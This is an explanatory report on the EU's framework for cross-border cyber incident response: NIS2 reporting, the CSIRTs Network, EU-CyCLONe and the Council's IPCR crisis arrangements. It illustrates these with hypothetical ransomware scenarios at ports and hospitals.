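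None of this is law yet, so companies still file separate reports. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has its own position, which was still pending on 22 October (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). There is no public sign of a vote since then.

The common NIS2 templates that governments agreed on in May 2026 may bring some relief sooner, since they don't depend on the portal. The Commission plans to adopt them formally, according to Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2*.

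### Countries without the law, and reports nobody can count

By January 2025, three months after the deadline, only six of the 27 EU countries had passed the national laws that put NIS2 into effect, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. Four still lacked complete laws on 8 July 2026, when the European Commission (2026) referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for a lump sum and daily penalties. It had already sent them formal letters in November 2024 and warnings in May 2025.

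The Dutch law has since taken effect, on 15 August 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*. Ireland still had no such law later that month and faced a penalty of €2.8 million plus daily fines, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026). The Irish minister responsible expected to complete the process by the end of the year. The threat of fines may be weaker than it looks, because countries rarely pay them. Governments usually pass the missing law while the case is under way, and the Commission then withdraws the case, according to The Record.

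These delays leave gaps in the warning system. If one of the three ports had been in France in July 2026, its terminal might have had no duty to report within 24 hours, and French officials would have relied more on Belgium to alert them.

Passing a law doesn't immediately fix this, because companies also have to know that it applies to them. Two days before the Dutch law took effect, only 2,942 of the 8,000 to 10,000 organisations it covers (29% to 37%) had registered, according to Monterie (2026), in *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)*. Some of the others may just have been late to register, but companies that don't know about the register are unlikely to send an early warning within 24 hours.

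It is hard to tell how well the reporting duties work where they apply. There appears to be no public EU-wide count of NIS2 notifications, and Article 23 doesn't require ENISA to publish its six-monthly findings. ENISA's analysis of incidents in the year to June 2025 is not such a count. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more attacks, more companies obeying the law or more countries having such a law. It would be more useful to know how long it typically takes, after a company discovers an incident, for a CSIRT in another affected country to hear of it.

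## The CSIRTs Network: cooperation between technical teams

CSIRTs learn of incidents in other countries mainly through the CSIRTs Network. Article 15 of NIS2 gives the network 16 tasks. Most begin with "to exchange", "to discuss" or "to cooperate", and none allows the network to give orders to a national team.

The network's members are the national CSIRTs and CERT-EU, and the European Commission attends as an observer. ENISA provides the secretariat and helps coordinate the response to an incident if members ask. The chair follows the Council presidency, and three countries share it for 18 months, according to *The EU CSIRTs Network*, a page by the French national team, CERT-FR. The page lists 39 teams, but it still cites the 2016 directive, so the number may have changed. Nineteen of the countries listed have one team each, and eight have two or three.

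ENISA's *Incident management* puts the number of CSIRTs in Europe at over 750, so the network contains roughly one in twenty. Many of the others serve a single bank, university or company and normally reach the network only through their national team.

### What members can ask of each other

| Activity | What starts it | What members do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine exchange | Nothing in particular, since it goes on every day | Share information on incidents, near misses, threats and vulnerabilities |
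| Discussion of an incident | A request from a member that the incident may affect | Exchange and discuss what they know |
| Coordinated response | A request from the member in whose country the incident came to light | Discuss a joint response and, where possible, carry it out |
| Mutual assistance | A request from a member that needs help | Help as far as their capacities and competences allow |
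| Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities | A report of a flaw that could seriously affect organisations in several countries | Agree on how to handle the flaw before the public learns of it |

In the ports case, the Portuguese terminal is still working at hour 27, when the Belgian software firm's early warning is due. The Portuguese CSIRT can already ask the network to discuss the attack, because Portugal is potentially affected. But it can't request a coordinated response, because the incident has so far been identified only in Belgium and Poland. The request would have to come from one of those two countries, and a government that wants to handle the matter quietly might not make it.

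The rules were weaker before NIS2. Under the 2016 directive, a CSIRT could refuse to join a discussion that might harm the investigation of the incident, but NIS2 dropped that exception. Members could also only discuss and "identify" a coordinated response, in the words of the 2017 Blueprint (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017), whereas NIS2 uses the word "implement". The *NIS2 Impact Study*, written by researchers at Tilburg University and published by the Dutch cybersecurity centre (NCSC), concluded that the new directive "considerably upgraded" the tasks and competences of CSIRTs. The study compared the laws, so it can't show whether the teams got enough staff for their new tasks.

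The text of NIS2 on Springlex (2022) requires CSIRTs to provide mutual assistance on request, but only "in accordance with their capacities and competencies". If Portugal asked for two malware analysts on day 3 of a ransomware outbreak and every other team was busy with the same outbreak, they could all decline without breaching the directive.

Vulnerability disclosure works differently because there may be no incident. Suppose a researcher in Lyon finds a flaw in the container software. If she publishes it at once, attackers can use it before the firm has a fix. She can instead report it, anonymously or not, to the French CSIRT that coordinates disclosure, and that CSIRT must follow up the report. Since ports in three other countries use the software, it should also work with its counterparts in the network where appropriate, as Springlex's copy of the directive sets out. Together they would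 try to agree with the firm on when to publish the fix and the details of the flaw.

ENISA's part in this work grew in 2025, when it launched the European Vulnerability Database, which records known flaws, whether attackers are exploiting them and how to limit the damage. It also became a "root" in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, the international scheme that gives each publicly known flaw a number. Without shared numbers, two CSIRTs can take hours to work out whether they are looking at the same flaw. According to ENISA, becoming a root makes it a central point of contact in the scheme for the network's members.

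### Procedures, modes and tools

The members hold three plenary meetings a year and exchange information daily. Working groups deal with governance, procedures and tools, and members review one another's teams. The details are in the network's standard operating procedures, which do not appear to be public.

According to CERT-FR, the network has several "cooperation modes", which it can trigger without delay when members need to exchange more information. Public sources list a default mode and an alert mode, but not the criteria for switching between them.

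ENISA's *Log4j vulnerability* is the best public account of an activation. Log4j is free software that programmers build into other programs to keep a log of events. A flaw discovered in December 2021 let attackers take over a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. A great many applications and web services contained Log4j, often without their owners' knowledge.

The network began following the flaw on Friday 10 December. It held its first call on Monday 13 December and moved to alert mode that day. Over the next month the members published advice, ran two surveys of the situation in their countries and met four times to discuss the results. They also helped the Dutch cybersecurity centre maintain a public list of vulnerable software. On 12 January 2022 the network returned to default mode, because there had been no large-scale or cross-border incidents.

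The network went on alert over a flaw before any large-scale incident had happened, when technical advice is most useful. The first call came only after the weekend, although members were already exchanging information by then. It is hard to tell how much the alert achieved, because ENISA does not report how many members answered the surveys, and there might have been no large-scale incident even without the alert.

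Less information is public about the network's tools. Many CSIRTs use MISP, open-source software that Luxembourg's CIRCL helps to maintain. An analyst enters an indicator of compromise once, and other teams can load it directly into their detection systems. ENISA's public page for the network, *CSIRTs Network*, collects members' warnings along with guidance on matters such as backups.

The Council of the European Union wants a common set of secure voice, video, messaging and document tools for confidential conversations. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to propose one, and the two networks and the EU institutions are to agree on it by the end of 2027. The Council also asked governments to prepare for a crisis in which the internet or the telephone network is down. The lack of such preparation has been a serious gap, because CSIRTs do most of their work online.

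### What passes between teams

By hour 30 of the ports case, the Belgian CSIRT might have three things worth sending. The first is indicators of compromise, such as the fingerprint of the ransomware file and the address of the server that controlled it. The second is a copy of the malware, which a better-equipped team could analyse. The third is advice, for example to disconnect the container program from the rest of a terminal's network until the firm has checked it.

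The most useful fact, how the attackers got in, is often missing. Muncaster reports that ENISA analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025 and identified the attackers' route for only 5% of the intrusions. National teams may know more than they have told ENISA.

The sender marks each item with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, which shows how far the information may travel. FIRST, the international association of response teams, maintains the protocol. Version 2.0, from 2022, has these labels:

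| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients, for instance the people in a meeting |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

If the Belgian CSIRT marks the fingerprint AMBER, the Portuguese CSIRT can pass it to the terminal in Portugal, which can then search its computers for it. If the Belgian CSIRT marks it RED, the Portuguese analysts will know what to look for but can't tell the terminal, so an overcautious label can make good information useless.

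The protocol has no legal force of its own. The Council describes it as an informal non-disclosure agreement, and classified information falls under separate, binding rules. Teams follow it mostly because a team that leaks will soon stop receiving useful information.

Technical data of this kind is easier to share than an assessment of an incident's impact, because it mostly describes the attacker. The Belgian CSIRT can send a file fingerprint to 26 countries without naming the firm, and an analyst in Lisbon can search for it without knowing anything about Belgian shipping. An impact assessment describes the victims, including which terminals have stopped, how many hours of stored plans the others have left and which country has run out of responders. This information would be useful to the attackers and to rival ports. A CSIRT also couldn't write the assessment alone, since port authorities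 and transport ministries hold most of the facts.

The difference is one of degree, though. A malware sample can contain the victim's passwords, and a ransom note may include a code that gives access to the victim's negotiations with the attackers. An IP address can count as personal data. NIS2 allows CSIRTs to send personal data even to teams outside the EU, but only under the conditions in EU data protection law. If an intelligence service supplied an indicator, sharing it may reveal how the service works.

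### Handing over to the crisis managers

When an incident could become large-scale, the network has to make this technical material usable for EU-CyCLONe. With ENISA's help, it combines the national CSIRTs' reports and passes on the result, along with technical assessments and advice on the incident's scale. EU-CyCLONe bases its own impact analysis on these findings, under a recital of NIS2 reproduced by Hannes Snellman.

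The combined report can reveal a pattern that no single country sees. In the ports case, Belgium would report ransomware at a software firm, and Poland would report a terminal that has stopped. Together, these reports point to one supplier as the cause, which could prompt readers to ask who else uses its program. But Portugal, where nothing has failed yet, might not send a report. The combined report would then leave out the port that could still benefit from a warning, unless someone asked the Belgian firm for its list of customers.

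ENISA also prepares a regular EU Cybersecurity Technical Situation Report with CERT-EU and Europol's cybercrime centre, in close cooperation with the member states. The report covers incidents and threats in general, which gives officials a baseline for judging a new attack. It depends on what governments send in. ENISA's management board wrote in the agency's report for 2025 that without the member states' support "there would be no common situational awareness". Muncaster reports that the EU's Court of Auditors found some duplication between ENISA's threat monitoring and the work of a situation centre that the Commission founded in 2022.

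The handover still lacks settled rules. NIS2 requires the two networks to agree on procedural arrangements, and in June 2025 the Council asked them to do so "without delay" for large-scale incidents. RTP's *Falhas na partilha de informação dificultam resposta da UE a ciberataques* (2026) reported in September 2026 that, in the auditors' view, the Blueprint had largely clarified who does what, but the CSIRTs Network still had no formal method of working jointly with its partners. In Muncaster's harsher account of the same audit, a lack of formally defined roles hampers cooperation between the CSIRTs and EU-CyCLONe. People who know each other can often manage without written rules, but the network can rely on this less because its chair changes every 18 months.

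### Uneven teams and a closed record

The network can share only what its members can find. A CSIRT with few analysts may receive a malware sample and have nobody free to examine it, and if an attack starts in its country, the other teams will get their first indicators late. *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies, lists "uneven capabilities" and insufficient information-sharing among the problems across the EU and the countries hoping to join it. An earlier ENISA study, summarised in Professional Security's *CSIRT study*, warned of fragmentation because the first NIS Directive left so much detail to national governments.

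NIS2 offers only a mild remedy. The network may discuss a particular CSIRT's capabilities and preparedness, but only if that CSIRT asks. A team that knows it is weak and wants a bigger budget might do so, but a team whose government prefers not to hear about its weaknesses can avoid the discussion by not asking. Members can also discuss NIS2 peer reviews, in which experts from other countries examine a state's cybersecurity arrangements, but those reviews are voluntary too.

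In January 2026 the Commission proposed a larger role for ENISA, which would take an active part in both networks and build shared stores of threat intelligence with bodies such as Europol. Bendiek and colleagues, who wrote the EuRepoC study, point out that the proposal assumes better operational mechanisms can close most of the gaps in coordination. Their doubt seems reasonable. A shared store would help a small CSIRT a good deal by letting it look up what larger teams had already found. But the auditors, as RTP quotes them, complained that little data was shared, and a shared store would not make a reluctant team contribute.

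This is hard for outsiders to judge, because there seems to be no public list of the network's activations and no public figures on how many requests members make or how often others respond. NIS2 requires the network to assess its progress every two years, with the first report due by 17 January 2025 and the next by 17 January 2027. But these reports go to the NIS Cooperation Group, whereas EU-CyCLONe has to report to the European Parliament and the Council.

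Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a list of requests for help would show attackers which countries are struggling. The dates and modes of past activations are much less sensitive. ENISA published them for Log4j when the network returned to default mode, and it could do the same for other alerts once they are over.

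## EU-CyCLONe: the link between technical teams and ministers

In EU-CyCLONe, the officials who manage cyber crises for their governments try to turn technical findings into the information ministers need. When engineers report that servers are down, for example, a health minister needs to know which hospitals have stopped taking patients, for how long, and what the government has to decide.

Suppose ransomware hits a program that hospital laboratories use to send test results to doctors. The CSIRTs Network's report might contain this finding:

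> Ransomware has encrypted the laboratory servers of 30 hospitals in four countries. Every hospital has clean backups. One engineer needs about two days to restore one hospital, and the supplier has six engineers who know the system.

Rewritten for ministers, it could become:

> Thirty hospitals can't send test results to their doctors: 14 in Austria, nine in Czechia, five in Slovenia and two in Croatia. Eleven have closed their emergency departments. The last hospital should be working again in about ten days, or in about five if governments can find six more engineers. Slovenia's other emergency departments will probably be full by tomorrow night. Ministers need to decide today whether to lend engineers, and whether Slovenia should get them first.

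The ten-day figure is simple arithmetic, since six engineers who each need two days per hospital restore three hospitals a day. The facts about emergency departments come from health ministries, which don't normally report to a CSIRT. Putting Slovenia first is a judgement that Austria, with almost half the hospitals, might dispute. The rewriting can also mislead the minister if a crisis manager drops the word "about", because the work would take fifteen days if each restoration took three days instead of two.

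### From a seminar in Madrid to Article 16

National authorities concluded at the Blue OLEx exercise in 2019 that the EU needed this middle level, but the idea was slightly older. In Industrial Cyber's *EU, ENISA, member states join forces on Blue OLEx ’23 tabletop exercises*, the network's Spanish chair traces it to a 2019 seminar in Madrid on large-scale incidents, whose first conclusion was that Europe needed an exercise "to develop the operational layer". The people behind the exercise already thought that something was missing, so its result is weaker evidence than it first appears, although the gap in the 2017 Blueprint was real.

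ENISA's launch statement of September 2020 listed two objectives for the network. Governments would consult one another on national response strategies, and they would jointly assess the impact they expected or observed, so that political leaders could use the assessments. Article 16 of NIS2 later gave the network a legal basis and a longer list of tasks.

### Five tasks

The list is in the European Union's *Article 16 European cyber crisis liaison organisation network (EU-CyCLONe)* (2022).

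**Preparedness** is the network's work between crises. Members take part in exercises together, and the Council of the European Union wants the network to keep an up-to-date list of every country's crisis authority and whom to call there, since an outdated phone number could delay contact by hours at night.

**Shared situational awareness** means that all the governments work from the same description of an incident. If Austria counts a hospital as closed when its emergency department shuts, but Czechia only when it admits nobody, someone has to notice the difference and ask about it, because the combined figure would be misleading. The members also have sources besides the CSIRTs Network. For example, ENISA tells them about relevant reports that manufacturers file under the Cyber Resilience Act. Cross-border cyber hubs, in which at least three countries pool their threat monitoring, should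 also pass on signs of a large-scale incident.

**Impact assessment and mitigation** are a single task in the law. After assessing how the laboratory attack affects patients, the members might propose, but can't require, that unaffected laboratories across the border process urgent samples or that the supplier restore children's hospitals first.

**Coordination and support for political decisions** should begin as soon as an incident could become large-scale. Under the Blueprint, EU-CyCLONe should then use the CSIRTs' information to brief the Council. In the hospital case, its members could therefore alert the Council while most emergency departments were still open.

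The last task is to **discuss national crisis plans**, but only if the country asks. A government with a poor plan can avoid the discussion by not asking, just as a weak CSIRT can in the CSIRTs Network.

### Officers, executives and a six-month chair

ENISA's *BlueOLEx 2024 exercise* explains that national representatives work at two levels, each with its own exercise. Officers take part in CySOPex and executives in BlueOLEx. In a real incident, officers presumably exchange information and draft assessments, while executives, who are senior managers of the national authorities, can make commitments on behalf of their agencies.

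The representative of the country that holds the Council presidency chairs the network, so the chair changes every six months. Ireland has chaired it since July 2026, although in late August it still had no national law implementing NIS2. If an attack began on 30 December, the chair would pass from Ireland to Lithuania within two days. The CSIRTs Network has a shared chair that lasts 18 months, so its leadership changes less often.

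As the secretariat, ENISA also provides the tools for secure exchange. ENISA's *Blue OLEx 2021* describes the agency as a "switchboard" between the networks and the decision-makers. Because ENISA serves both networks, its staff are probably best placed to notice when one has information the other lacks. They may need more help to do this well. In ENISA's report on 2025, the management board wrote that the agency needs more specialised expertise with an operational link to the member states.

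The Commission's proposal of January 2026 would expand ENISA's role, making it what Bendiek and colleagues call a hub for shared situational awareness. If ENISA collected the figures, crisis managers would have more time to interpret them.

The Commission changes from observer to member when a large-scale incident threatens services that NIS2 covers. It would be a member in the hospital case, because NIS2 covers health. It would probably remain an observer if the attack hit only the computers of four countries' armed forces, since the directive largely leaves defence to governments.

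Article 16 doesn't specify who decides whether this condition applies, or what a member may do that an observer may not. The network's rules of procedure may settle both points, but they don't appear to be public. In practice, the Commission's contacts may matter more than its status as a member or observer. Under the Blueprint, the Commission should pass information between EU-CyCLONe and the EU's other crisis mechanisms, such as civil protection, and much of what ministers need to know about an incident's effects comes from outside the cyber agencies.

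### What EU-CyCLONe cannot do

EU-CyCLONe has no responders of its own and no authority over anyone else's. It can't compel a member to share information, and it can't activate the IPCR, the Council's crisis arrangements.

| Decision | Who takes it | EU-CyCLONe's part |
|---|---|---|
| Sending responders to a hospital | The country concerned | It can point out shortages and propose how to share specialists |
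| Telling other governments what has happened | Each country, mostly by choice | It offers a secure channel and a place to compare accounts |
| Activating the CSIRTs Network | The CSIRTs Network | It can cooperate but has no vote |
| Activating the IPCR | The Council presidency | It can brief the Council |
| Informing the public | Each country | It can collect national messages and give the Council an overview |
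| Reviewing an incident afterwards | ENISA, if the country concerned approves | It can request the review |

The most serious of these limits is probably that EU-CyCLONe cannot compel its members to share information. If Croatia reported nothing about its two hospitals, the other members could ask, and they might read about the closures in the press, but Article 16 gives them no power to demand an answer. The assessment would then go to ministers with a gap in it. Marking the gap would at least be honest, because ministers might otherwise take Croatia's silence as good news.

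The limit on activating the IPCR matters less because the network's chair comes from the country that holds the Council presidency, which decides on activation. A worried chair can therefore raise the matter within their own government, although the crisis managers and the officials who run the presidency may work in different ministries. The drawback is that if that country is also the worst hit, its officials have to run the national response and the European discussion at the same time.

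### Two reports and a first work programme

Article 16 requires EU-CyCLONe to send the European Parliament and the Council a report on its work every 18 months. The Austrian parliament's public register lists the first two. The first (EU-CyCLONe, 2024) is dated 17 July 2024, the day it was due. The second (EU-CyCLONe, 2026) went to the Council's working party on cyber issues for its meeting on 16 February 2026. The register lists it under 4 February, 18 days after the deadline, though the network may have finished it earlier.

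Neither report's text appears to be public, so outsiders can't use the reports to learn how often the network has activated, how long its assessments took or which governments contributed. The second report is marked LIMITE, which the Council uses for documents it doesn't release automatically, and its annex 7 is titled "Timeline". The next report is due by 17 July 2027.

Besides the common severity scale, the Blueprint asks EU-CyCLONe to compile a list of lessons from past incidents and to look for ways to work with the EU's military cyber bodies. It also asks for detailed diagrams showing who sends which information to whom, who makes decisions and who writes which reports. The diagrams were due in June 2026, but there is no public sign of them. They would be useful, since three months later the EU's auditors complained that roles were not formally defined.

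The network also adopted its first work programme, for 2026–2027. The 2026 Cyber Europe exercise then tested the new Blueprint, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. Members met in Dublin on 6 and 7 October, but the Irish Presidency's *EU CyCLONe Meeting* page lists no agenda or results. More broadly, the auditors found in Special Report 19/2026 that the EU's cooperation framework is making progress but is only partly effective, according to a summary by CDE Universitat de València (2026).

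### Judgement or delay

A middle layer adds delay. In the hospital case, a hospital tells its CSIRT, the CSIRT tells the national crisis authority, the authority tells EU-CyCLONe, and EU-CyCLONe briefs the Council. If each step takes three hours, the Council gets its first joint briefing after half a day. At every step someone can lose a caveat or soften an embarrassing sentence, and a text that 27 governments can accept may be too bland to act on. Critics could also point out that an older set of EU crisis procedures, ENISA's *Standard Operational Procedures to manage multinational cyber-crises*, emphasised that managing a crisis successfully requires "direct links" to political leaders, and an extra layer makes the link less direct.

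A government can still consult its own experts without going through EU-CyCLONe. Austria's crisis authority can phone the Austrian health minister at once, and Austria can move its patients to other hospitals without the EU's permission. The Council can also ask the Commission for a briefing without waiting for EU-CyCLONe. The delay mainly affects decisions that several governments must make together, such as who gets the six extra engineers.

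Without a middle layer, ministers would start those decisions with four national accounts that count closed hospitals differently. Their staff would have to reconcile the figures, which would also take time, and most of them would have less practice than crisis managers who have compared such figures in exercises. The crisis managers should be faster, and they are more likely to notice that the ten-day figure depends on a guess about one engineer's work.

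They can also keep minor incidents away from ministers, who would soon stop paying attention if they got a call about every attack. But alerting ministers too late to a serious incident is more dangerous than alerting them too often. A crisis manager who has raised one false alarm may wait too long before raising the next, and the people who could overrule that decision won't know about the incident.

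The layer is probably worth the delay it adds when an incident affects countries differently and takes days to repair, as in the hospital case. It is less useful when the damage is done within hours, because the assessment may arrive after the event. To measure the delay, outsiders would need to know when the CSIRTs first shared their findings, when EU-CyCLONe finished its first assessment and when the presidency received it. The "Timeline" annex might contain these times or only list meetings.

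Crisis managers can avoid much of the delay by starting work alongside the engineers instead of waiting for them to finish. The rules allow this, because EU-CyCLONe can activate without the CSIRTs Network. But separate activation can leave half the work undone. If only the CSIRTs Network activates, specialists across Europe may analyse the ransomware while nobody at EU level counts closed emergency departments. Crisis managers may have to estimate repair times from press reports and the supplier's promises if EU-CyCLONe activates alone.

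The Blueprint deals with this problem mostly in one direction, by requiring the CSIRTs Network to advise EU-CyCLONe. It has no matching provision for cases where crisis managers see serious effects before the engineers see a serious attack, which could easily happen after a faulty update.

It would help if, whenever one network activates, the other held a call within three hours to decide whether to join. Each would still decide for itself, but neither could stay inactive simply because nobody had raised the question. The two networks could add this small rule to the joint procedures that NIS2 already requires them to agree on.

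## How a cyber crisis reaches ministers: the 2025 Blueprint and the Council's crisis arrangements

EU-CyCLONe can brief the Council, but it can't make governments respond together. The IPCR is meant to do that in crises of every kind, from earthquakes to epidemics. It dates from 2013, and *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018), a binding legal act, sets out its current rules.

Under that decision, a crisis is a situation with such wide-ranging impact or political significance that it needs a timely response at EU political level. The Blueprint defines a cyber crisis differently, so an incident can meet one definition but not the other. For example, a leak of ministers' private messages might justify using the IPCR even if ports and hospitals were working normally.

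### Monitoring, information sharing and full activation

The lightest option is a monitoring page on the IPCR's protected web platform, where governments and EU bodies can share information. The Council's permanent staff, the General Secretariat, can create one if the presidency agrees. Contributions are voluntary, nobody has to write an ISAA report, and the Council does not count monitoring as activating the IPCR.

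Information-sharing mode counts as activation, so the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service must produce ISAA reports, which combine what governments and agencies know and analyse how the situation could develop. The presidency gives them guidance on what political leaders need. Governments only have to "endeavour" to contribute, and the EU treaties let them withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. Cyprus used this mode for a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. Politis' *Cyprus Activates EU Crisis Mechanism to Monitor Hantavirus Outbreak* explains that the mode helps officials find gaps without triggering decisions at the highest political level.

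Full activation adds the preparation of joint response measures, mainly at roundtables that the presidency convenes and chairs. The presidency must invite the Commission, the diplomatic service and the office of the President of the European Council, and it invites affected countries and outside experts as appropriate. According to the Council of the EU's *IPCR working methods under the Swedish Presidency* (2023), roundtables normally bring together officials, though ambassadors or ministers can meet in the same format. Participants adopt operational conclusions and draft proposals, but the Council makes the formal decisions.

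### Who can start it

Any government may invite the presidency to activate the IPCR, but the presidency decides whether to do so. It must first consult the Commission, the EU's foreign policy chief and, as appropriate, the affected countries, but it doesn't have to consult EU-CyCLONe.

Leaving the decision to one country avoids a vote among 27, but a hesitant presidency can delay the decision because the rules set no deadline for answering a request. As a partial safeguard, the General Secretariat, the Commission and the diplomatic service can together start information-sharing mode after consulting the presidency, but they can't start full activation.

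The exception is the solidarity clause, Article 222. If a country invokes it, the presidency must immediately activate the IPCR in full, without the usual consultation, and keep it in full mode for as long as the invocation lasts. An affected country has no other way to force full activation, but to invoke the clause it would have to argue that its cyber incident was a terrorist attack or a disaster.

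In September 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a further route, an Emergency Security Protocol that would let any one country summon all 27 governments over a cyberattack, sabotage or a similar threat. The presidency would no longer decide whether to meet. *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage* (Martin, 2026) reports that the protocol is modelled on Article 4 of the NATO treaty. However, *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026), a commentary from the EU's own security studies institute (EUISS), argues that the EU already has enough instruments and needs to combine them better. It says the protocol's value depends on advance planning and a shared assessment of the threat. This seems right, since a quick meeting achieves little if each minister arrives with a different account of the damage.

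### No activation for a cyber incident

The Council publishes a list of activations on its page Council of the EU's *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)*. As of early October 2026, it contained these:

| Crisis | Highest mode | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Migration and refugees | Full | Information sharing from October 2015, full since November 2015 |
| COVID-19 | Full | Full from 2 March 2020, ended 4 May 2023 |
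| Russia's war against Ukraine | Full | Since 27 February 2022 |
| Earthquake in Türkiye and Syria | Full | After the earthquake of 6 February 2023, ended 2 May 2023 |
| Situation in the Middle East | Full | Monitoring from 16 October 2023, full since 19 October 2023 |
| Foreign interference in the European elections | Information sharing | 24 April to 25 June 2024, then monitoring until June 2025 |
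| Hantavirus outbreak | Information sharing | Ended 3 July 2026, followed by monitoring |

None of these was a cyber incident. The closest case is election interference, where the main worry was disinformation. Governments had used the IPCR to rehearse for cyberattacks by 2018, but there is no known case of its use in a real one.

The other cases give some idea of how quickly the IPCR is activated. The presidency activated it in full three days after Russia invaded Ukraine and twelve days after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The response to migration in 2015 was slower. According to EUISS, Luxembourg, which then held the presidency, opened a monitoring page in mid-September and moved to information sharing only at the end of October. Full activation for a cyber incident is unlikely to be faster than it was for Ukraine, because the incident's impact would probably have to be assessed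 first, while the invasion was obviously a crisis.

### The response chapter, level by level

The response chapter of the Council's Blueprint sets out what each level should do in a large-scale incident, whether or not the IPCR is active.

At the technical level, the CSIRTs Network investigates and reports to EU-CyCLONe. It should also set up contact points with Europol, the EU's police agency, so that investigators and engineers can exchange technical data.

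At the operational level, EU-CyCLONe prepares its impact assessment while governments deal with the effects at home. If the incident spreads to several sectors, the Commission should analyse the combined effects, propose options for a joint response plan, and pass information between EU-CyCLONe and those sectors' crisis bodies. An annex to the Blueprint lists twelve crisis mechanisms for health and seven for food, but none for drinking water, digital infrastructure or public administration. In a crisis affecting water companies, EU-CyCLONe would therefore have no EU-level counterpart in the sector to contact.

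At the political level, the Council may ask the Commission, the foreign policy chief and EU-CyCLONe for briefings. It can then decide on a response, including diplomatic measures against the attacker.

All of this work continues under full IPCR activation, but political coordination moves to the roundtables. Participants can identify a gap in the response, invite an EU body to fill it and have that body report back at the next meeting. EU-CyCLONe should contribute to the ISAA reports, but the presidency need only "consider" inviting it to the roundtables. If it isn't invited, the Commission and the diplomatic service will have to explain the figures it compiled.

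### The ports case from first alert to roundtable

In the ports case, the Belgian software firm's early warning arrives at hour 27, after the terminals in Belgium and Poland have stopped. Suppose that Ireland holds the Council presidency, as it does until the end of 2026, and that everyone acts promptly once the warning arrives. The times below are invented, but the actors and documents follow NIS2, the Blueprint and the IPCR decision.

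| Hour | Who acts | What they produce | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Belgian CSIRT | Notice to Poland, Portugal and ENISA | Required, where appropriate |
| 30 | CSIRTs Network | Activation, then file fingerprints and advice | Activation optional |
| 34 | CSIRTs Network, with ENISA | Combined national reports, and advice that the incident may be large-scale | Recommended |
| 36 | EU-CyCLONe | Activation, then a request for national figures | Optional |
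| 44 | EU-CyCLONe | Impact assessment and a briefing for the Council | Assessment is a legal task without a deadline; briefing recommended |
| 48 | General Secretariat, with Ireland's agreement | Monitoring page | Optional |
| 60 | Irish presidency | Decision to start information-sharing mode | Optional, after required consultation |
| 72 | Commission and diplomatic service | First ISAA report | Required once the mode is active |
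| 80 | Irish presidency | Decision on full activation | Optional, after required consultation |
| 96 | Irish presidency and its guests | Roundtable conclusions and draft proposals | Roundtable recommended; proposals required where needed |

In the briefing at hour 44, the Council might hear that two ports have stopped, that Portugal's backup will probably fail the next day and that repairs will take a week. By hour 60 the Portuguese port has stopped too, and Portugal has asked for outside help.

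The ISAA report can then include information that cyber officials don't have. Transport officials can find out which other ports have free berths, health officials which medicines are stuck, and diplomats whether a foreign state seems to be behind the attack. At the roundtable, somebody notices that no one is tracking the refrigerated medicines, so Ireland invites the Commission to track them and report back the next day. The participants also draft a plan for dividing the diverted ships among other ports, which the Council can adopt.

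No one has to involve ministers until hour 60. Ireland could reasonably stop at information sharing, because ships can still use other ports and the incident may not be a cyber crisis. If Portugal disagreed, it could ask Ireland to reconsider, but it could force full activation only by invoking the solidarity clause, which would be a drastic response to a container backlog.

### The public, NATO and the armed forces

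An informal network of government and EU communication specialists can help governments align what they tell the public. Under the IPCR decision, the response must include common messages once the IPCR is active. In the ports case, common messages could stop one government from promising full shelves while its neighbour advises people to stock up.

Under the Blueprint, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief should set up contact points with NATO to exchange information in a cyber crisis. They can build on a technical agreement that CERT-EU and NATO made in 2016. The exchange must be "inclusive, reciprocal and non-discriminatory", presumably so that EU countries outside NATO, such as Austria and Ireland, are not left out. The Blueprint also envisages a joint staff exercise within the EU Integrated Resolve series. The 2026 edition of the series, on a hybrid crisis that mixes several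 kinds of threat, ran from 19 October to 20 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders* (2026).

The provisions on armed forces are weaker. EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs Network should look for ways to work with national cyber commanders and with MICNET, a network of military response teams. The Council invites a country that uses military responders in a large-scale incident to tell EU-CyCLONe, but only if the country and whoever supplied the responders both agree. EU-CyCLONe could therefore offer Poland help restoring its terminal without knowing that soldiers were already providing the same kind of help.

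### What governments changed

Governments negotiated the Blueprint for just over three months after the European Commission proposed it in February 2025. Several of their changes gave them more time or more freedom.

| Subject | Commission, February 2025 | Council, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cyber crisis exists | Depends on the IPCR's activation procedure | Depends on a separate definition |
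| Trade bans against hostile states | Use them more effectively | Omitted |
| Services that look up internet addresses | Include at least one based in the EU, such as DNS4EU | Omitted |
| Crisis messaging | Tools using the Matrix protocol | Tools using an open protocol, without naming one |
| Common classification | Crisis vocabulary within 12 months | Severity levels within 24 months |
| Public communication | The Council should coordinate it | Governments and EU bodies should aim to coordinate it |
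| Use of military responders | The country should inform EU-CyCLONe and the cyber commanders | The Council invites the country to inform EU-CyCLONe and the diplomatic service, if user and provider agree |

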